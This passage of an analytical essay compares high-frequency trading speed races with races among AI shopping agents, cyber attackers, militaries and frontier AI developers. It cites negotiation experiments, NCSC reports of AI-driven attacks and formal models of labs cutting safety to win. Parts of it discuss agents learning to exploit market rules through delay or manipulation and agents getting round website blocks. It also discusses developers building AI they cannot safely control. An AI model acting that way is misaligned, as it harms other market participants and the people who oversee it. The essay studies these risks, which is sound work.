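Suppose two families want the last room in a hotel. The room is worth $300 more than the next-best hotel to the first family and $100 more to the second. If the hotel gives the room to whichever family's assistant books first, and the assistants are equally fast, the second family gets it half the time. If the assistants bargain instead, the first family can pay the second $150 to go elsewhere, and both do better than if the second family had taken the room. Computing power that finds this agreement creates up to $200 of value. Extra computing power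 that only changes the payment from $150 to $160 creates no value, because the second family gains what the first loses.

Faster negotiation can be valuable in itself when a deal loses value over time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers in which each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. The agents agreed about 99% of the time and captured about 95% of the possible value before losses from delay. But they took three rounds on average, where ideal bargainers would have needed one or two, and only about 66% of the value remained after those losses. Settling in fewer rounds would have left more for both sides. In the trading race, by contrast, investors gain nothing when every firm becomes faster.

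High-frequency negotiation could most resemble the trading speed race when goods are scarce. A customer choosing among many restaurants can wait, but a family that waits may lose the last hotel room. Aldridge points out that new technical standards let AI agents use tools, make payments and prove their identity, but do not decide who gets something scarce. If sellers keep giving scarce goods to whoever asks first, they will reward the fastest assistant, as exchanges reward the fastest trader, and no customer can escape the race by telling an assistant to be patient.

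Tomašev and colleagues make an argument about what could happen, but they give no model or experiment to show how likely it is. Later evidence supports parts of the argument. Agents reward fast replies, better agents get better deals, and slow bargaining can waste value. But Xu and Zhu's results suggest that a buyer without rivals will stop well short of negotiating with every seller, even when each negotiation takes few resources.

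### Market rules as a part of alignment

AI alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users want. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that in markets it should also cover the rules under which agents interact. An agent that learns from experience will learn what those rules reward, which may include speed, delay or manipulation. A latency race can therefore be rational for every agent, and correcting individual agents may not stop it.

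Aldridge and Inverso et al. both cite an older experiment that shows how much rules can affect a market's performance. In 1993 Gode and Sunder simulated traders that bid at random, restricted only in that they could not trade at a loss. Markets of these traders captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as markets of people did, but not when the restriction was removed.

Inverso and colleagues want designers to write market rules in precise mathematical form before agents use them. In the system they are developing, buy and sell orders react with one another somewhat as chemicals do, and a better order blocks a worse one from trading. A designer could then prove, for example, that every trade follows the order of priority, or that the market never leaves two compatible orders unmatched. Simulations cannot prove such properties because they cover only some of the possible sequences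 of events.

These proofs would not be enough to prevent a race. A continuous order book can follow its priority rules perfectly and still reward sniping. Inverso and colleagues accept that sniping is a strategic response to the rules and that a simple check would not catch it. Designers would also need to ask, as economists do, what a self-interested agent would do under each rule. The proposal is a short position paper and includes no experiment with AI agents.

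The Microsoft market also shows that the same rules can produce different results with different agents. Its rules let assistants wait, so a patient assistant would remove the reward for speed without any change to the market. The operator could have much the same effect by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together, which would protect customers whose assistants are impatient. Where goods are scarce, only a remedy imposed by the operator would work.

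Unclear rules can also cause races over things other than speed. Many websites block automated visitors, including agents that act for a paying customer, and agent developers look for ways around the blocks. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, call this an arms race that uses up much social value. They propose that anyone allowed to use a service should normally be free to send an authorised agent. The agent would identify itself, and the website could restrict it only to prevent a specific harm. As in the trading race, each side spends money to counter the other's efforts, and a common rule could make much of that spending unnecessary.

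### Markets where nobody learns

Businesses in the Microsoft experiment could not buy faster connections. They also could not discover from past sales that fast replies won orders because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier purchases. The experiment therefore shows that fast replies were rewarded, but it did not test whether businesses would respond with an arms race, which remains a prediction.

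Learning could change the result in either direction. Businesses that lost orders to faster rivals would probably invest in speed. Customers who found they had overpaid might switch to assistants that compare offers, which would make speed less profitable. A useful experiment would run the market many times, let businesses pay for faster replies, and show customers the offers they had missed.

If most customers relied on two or three models, one model's habit of taking the first offer could set the terms for a large part of a market. A single update to that model could also remove the habit, whereas trading firms have no similarly easy way to end their speed race.

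Agents that shop on real websites still have more basic problems. In November, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reported on a test by the payments company Visa in which AI agents failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television.

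## Rival states and AI developers: which features of the trading race carry over

The operator of an online market can hold every offer until a deadline, and an exchange can delay orders from traders trying to exploit outdated prices, but nobody can impose such delays on rival armies. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses the trading race to argue that competition over speed could push people out of military decisions.

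### An "arms race in speed"

Scharre made the comparison with trading briefly in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and developed it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He thinks people and machines working together would make the best decisions in war, but people take time to decide. If one army lets its machines decide alone, its rival's officers may be too slow to respond. The rival then automates more of its own decisions, even if it distrusts the machines. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if those decisions were bad.

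Once both sides have automated, neither has a lead, and leaders on both sides have less control over how far a war spreads and when it ends. The two trading firms in the earlier prisoner's dilemma also ended up worse off after both bought speed. Scharre often warns of a "flash war" as well, by analogy with flash crashes. That is a separate question about accidents, because the pressure to automate would exist even if every weapon worked as its makers intended.

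Some military automation does not come from this pressure. Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because the crew may have too little time to respond. Such a system protects the ship even if every other navy has one, much as automatic quotes helped investors in New York. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre described how this small area of machine control might grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight along a whole front while people watch and adjust general instructions.

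### Small budgets and slow adoption

Scharre does not think military spending on AI amounts to an arms race. He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rival states. Defence budgets normally grew by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race they grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. In 2020 the US defence department spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. AI spending would have had to rise from $5 billion to $40 billion in one year to add just five percentage points to that budget's growth.

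In a later podcast for the Carnegie Council, Scharre put AI's share of the US military budget at about 1% and said it was not a priority. One reason is that the technology now comes from private companies. The defence department's share of the world's research spending fell from 36% in 1960 to 3%, and its purchasing system is poorly suited to buying commercial products. By October 2025 Scharre was describing the contest between America and China as one over adoption, in which getting a technology first matters less than working out how best to use it.

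A race in speed can happen even when budgets are small. Trading firms built towers to save a few microseconds even though the prize for sniping is tiny compared with the value of the shares traded. Scharre also distinguishes a race in speed from an arms race in the usual sense. But his point about adoption weakens the comparison with trading, because a faster link helps a trading firm on the day it opens, whereas an army may need years to learn how to use a new weapon. Trading is therefore a better guide to single engagements between machines than to the wider competition between armed forces.

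### Five features compared

Five features of the trading race help explain both why firms cannot stop racing and why the damage stays small. Some carry over to other races much more than others.

| Feature of the trading race | AI delegates in commerce | Cyber attack and defence | Military decisions | Development of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort does not enlarge the prize | True of haggling over a price, but not of finding better deals | No. Attackers can enlarge the prize and defenders can shrink it | Partly. The balance of power may stay the same while war becomes worse | No. Research also produces useful systems |
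| Rank earns the reward | Yes, if goods are scarce or assistants take the first offer | Between attacker and defender, but much less among attackers | Yes, though skilful use can matter more than being first | Partly. Leaders gain most, but followers can find users |
| Tiny leads decide | Sometimes | Minutes can matter if a weakness is already exposed | In some engagements, but rarely in adoption | Leads last months, but could matter more if progress accelerates |
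| Losses are limited to money | Mostly | No | No | No |
| One body sets the rules | Within one marketplace | No one does for attackers | No | Possible within a country, but not yet between rivals |

### Whether effort enlarges the prize

The fixed prize is the feature of the trading race that fits AI development worst. In trading, the prize stays the same however much firms spend on speed, and a chain of microwave towers that puts one firm a microsecond ahead does little for anyone else. A better AI model is useful to its customers even if a rival releases an equally good one the next day.

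Scharre compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and reports that between 1830 and 1890 income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7% in Russia. Those gains were not simply taken from Russia, so counting all AI investment as waste because companies are competing would be a serious mistake.

But industrialisation also changed the balance of power. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. A country could become richer and still lose power if others grew faster. An investment can therefore benefit the people who use it and also lead its owners to compete for rank.

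Military competition can be worse than a fight over a fixed prize. Two states may both spend heavily and end up with the same balance of power, as trading firms end up with the same chances of winning, but they may also make war itself more harmful. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on the same weapon, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either side gaining a significant advantage.

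Whether shopping agents create value depends on what they are doing. Finding out which of two families values a hotel room more can create value, but haggling over the payment only moves money between the families.

### What a lead is worth

A sniper that arrives 5 microseconds late gets nothing, but an AI company that arrives late can still gain something. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated that the gap in cyber security was six to seven months.

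Second place is worth more in AI than in a sniping race, because models that are months behind the leaders still have many users, including criminals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says attackers are combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models".

That could change if AI speeds up AI research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period that starts when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period takes 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three. A company three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. These figures are a scenario, not a forecast, but they show how a gap that matters little in 2026 could matter a lot later.

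The value of a military lead also depends on the situation. A few seconds can decide whether a ship stops a missile, but a country that adopts a new aircraft a few months early may gain very little. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, and no increase in its computers' speed would have made up for that.

### Attackers, defenders and open doors

Scharre's argument may apply soonest to computer networks. Software already works at machine speed there, without the logistics that slow an army down, and he told Rodriguez that he expects AI to spread fastest in cyber warfare. An unpatched vulnerability in a network resembles a stale quote because its owner wants to remove it before attackers can use it, and one owner may face many attackers.

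On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' agents work faster than human hackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They can find in minutes an unprotected connection or forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC based its warning on incidents in several sectors, so it is better evidence of a trend than of the total damage.

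These agents appear to serve their principals well enough. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. More obedient agents would not reduce this kind of harm, because their principals intend it.

The NCSC also says that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Trading differs in an important way, because a liquidity provider has to leave quotes in the book to do business, and any of them can go stale without warning. An organisation that deletes an old key removes the weakness, so the attackers' speed no longer matters.

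Speed matters more for newly discovered flaws. Suppose attackers need ten days to exploit a flaw and defenders need twenty to repair it, so the organisation is exposed for ten days. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, attackers need one day and defenders two, and the exposure falls to one day. Making everyone faster could therefore help the defender in cyber security, whereas in a sniping race it leaves the owner of the quote just as likely to lose. However, faster attackers might also do more damage each day and find more flaws.

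However, attackers and defenders are gaining speed at different rates. In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC was reporting such a rise. The NCSC has a longer-term plan for defensive agents that find weaknesses and contain breaches at machine speed (Futurescot), but Chismon does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on.

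Cyber defence also has a public benefit that sniping lacks. When a software maker repairs a flaw, every customer that installs the repair is safer and attackers have fewer targets to fight over, whereas a faster sniper only takes trades from other snipers.

### When racers give up safety

In the 2015 trading model, firms buy speed with money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety instead. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

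A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, since the AI succeeds with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. But a team that would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams, has made a disaster more likely by d. The gain and the loss balance when:

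s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety.)

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. As in trading, the racers' efforts cancel out, and each team wins half the time, just as it would if both had chosen complete safety. But here the reduced safety also cuts each team's chance of building a successful AI from one in two to one in four.

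The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for some simple cases:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

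In the AI race model, danger usually rises with the number of teams, whereas in the trading model investors pay the same spread whether there are 10 fast firms or 20. Danger in the AI model always rises with hostility between teams. It falls when capability matters more, because cutting safety then does less to help a team win.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, capped at 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 80%, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 10%, so a close race is much more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In trading, the winning margin doesn't matter to anyone once the race is over.

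An AI delegate is faithful by definition, but this model concerns an earlier stage, when developers could disastrously build an AI they cannot safely control. A race to build AI could thus determine whether anyone gets a faithful delegate at all. We can learn little about that danger from the trading race, because its programs are perfectly obedient and nobody in it still has to work out how to control them.

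The model also reduces safety to a single choice and assumes that all safety work slows a team down, although some of it may make a product more useful. Its percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates of real risk.

### Fast code and careful code

Trading firms face a small version of the same choice. Budish, Cramton and Shim raised it with the American futures regulator when they recommended batch auctions. In a continuous market, a program that checks its work for errors takes slightly longer to send an order, so firms have a reason to leave out checks and accept less reliable code. The economists gave microwave links, which are faster than fibre but less reliable, as a similar case.

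Suppose a check takes 10 microseconds. In London, where the most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, a firm that ran the check would lose many races it could have won. In an auction held every 100 milliseconds, those 10 microseconds matter only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of the interval, so the firm can run the check and lose almost no trades. Batching would not prevent programming errors, as the economists acknowledged, but it would remove most of the reward for risking them. Their argument was informal, and they did not measure how many checks firms skip.

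The trading race and the AI race modeled in *Racing to the Precipice* both reward competitors for leaving out precautions, but the losses fall on different people. A trading firm with faulty code usually loses its own money first, which gives it a reason to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, and a team that is about to lose the race has little reason to care about adding to the risk.

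Armies face this choice too. Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. No enemy was about to field a rival Osprey, so the case shows that schedule pressure can lead an organisation to sacrifice testing even without a race, and a race would add to that pressure.

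Time to think can also be a safeguard. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated that America had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would use so few and did not report an attack to his superiors. A system built to respond as quickly as possible would have left no time to question the warning.

### How hard AI companies would race

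In Gan's model, three AI companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The company that finishes first gets a larger share of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three have. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the added danger.

In Gan's model, companies that race get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to make the companies as well off as possible as a group would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If the companies could still race but each had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the model's starting assumption, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

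A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than the common rule, because its rivals would slow down only partly. It would also lose ground to them. Gan calculates that halving the computing power spent on research from the start would delay arrival from 18 months to 22.1, which is a longer delay than Raschka's three-month gap between closed and downloadable models.

The 75% is a judgement that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied in a worked example, not an estimate from data. Gan also tests 25%. More importantly, Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the assumed speed. At that speed, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the companies' disregard for the harm to one another would explain turning down a reduction of only 0.0075, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest for first place. The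 calculation shows how strong that contest would have to be, but not that companies hurry because of it. They might also race because their executives think the danger is far below 75%.

Other models differ on whether a larger danger would slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that two sides race however large the catastrophe would be. A side that expects its rival to go ahead will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it goes first, so the size of the damage does not affect its decision. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan cites, a low risk leads to endless racing but a high risk prevents it. The models differ partly on whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. If it does, a side that cares about survival has a reason to slow down even without an agreement.

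Experimental evidence on how competitors behave is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks with safety when they were behind, which fits the idea that rank matters. However, the finding came from exploratory analysis. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment left out the shared danger that makes races between AI companies most worrying.

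Racing may also leave less time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that faster development gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, and that competition draws people and AI labour away from safety work. The trading race has no equivalent, because an investor's losses do not depend on how long researchers have studied the latest microwave link.

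### Who could change the rules

Scharre points out that markets have a regulator that can force competitors to cooperate, while states would have to arrange any cooperation themselves. He told Rodriguez that a speed limit on warfare was appealing but that he did not know how anyone would enforce it. More modestly, he proposes that states test their systems properly, tell one another how they do it, and agree on codes of conduct. He also wants officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race", since a rival that believes there is one may cut its own testing.

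AI companies do have governments above them. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Anthropic's chief executive called it only a start. The accord mentions possible future laws but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

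Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not change what a company gains by getting ahead. A batch auction, by contrast, removes most of the advantage of being first. The accord could still reduce the danger if the audits made companies more careful.

In Gan's model, the nearest equivalent to a batch auction is for every company to publish its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would publish late and keep some work private, as Gan acknowledges, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. Publication could also help the attackers the NCSC worries about. An exchange can remove the advantage of speed much more easily, because it only has to change how its own computers handle orders.

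An agreement to slow down would do more good in AI than in trading. Trading firms that agreed to stay slow would keep the savings, and investors would pay the same spread. If AI companies agreed to slow down and the danger fell as much as Gan's model suggests, everyone else would be safer too. They might also wait longer for useful products, which Gan's calculation does not include.

### Whether delegates could keep a truce

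Unlike trading chips, AI agents that use language can negotiate. Tomašev and colleagues think markets of AI agents could allow unprecedented coordination. They propose digital credentials to help agents establish trust, and describe an agent that uses a blockchain to prove how much information it has collected. Similar tools might help rivals prove that they had kept to a limit on computing power, or that a weapon still required a person's approval. Agents could also check compliance continuously, whereas human inspectors visit only from time to time.

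Faithfulness alone would not make such a truce reliable, because a faithful delegate would help its government break the agreement if the government decided to. To make its promise credible to its rival, the government would have to give up some control over the delegate, or both sides would need some other safeguard, such as joint control of the computers involved.

Software is also hard to inspect from outside. Scharre notes that states can count one another's ships and tanks but cannot easily tell, without fighting, whose drone-control algorithm is better. One side could show inspectors a cautious program and later use a different one. But AI may make physical preparations harder to hide. Scharre cites American intelligence before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when satellite images and other sources revealed the build-up and helped convince European allies that an attack was coming.

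A race can make these checks harder to arrange. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and would make it much harder for America and China to cooperate on safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason for caution about openness. In the example with half the enmity, revealing every team's capability raises the chance of disaster from zero to 42%, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, joining their projects or agreeing to take more care than competition would allow. The order of disclosure and agreement probably matters. Rivals that have agreed on limits need information to check compliance, but rivals that disclose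 their capabilities first and then fail to agree could end up in a more dangerous race.
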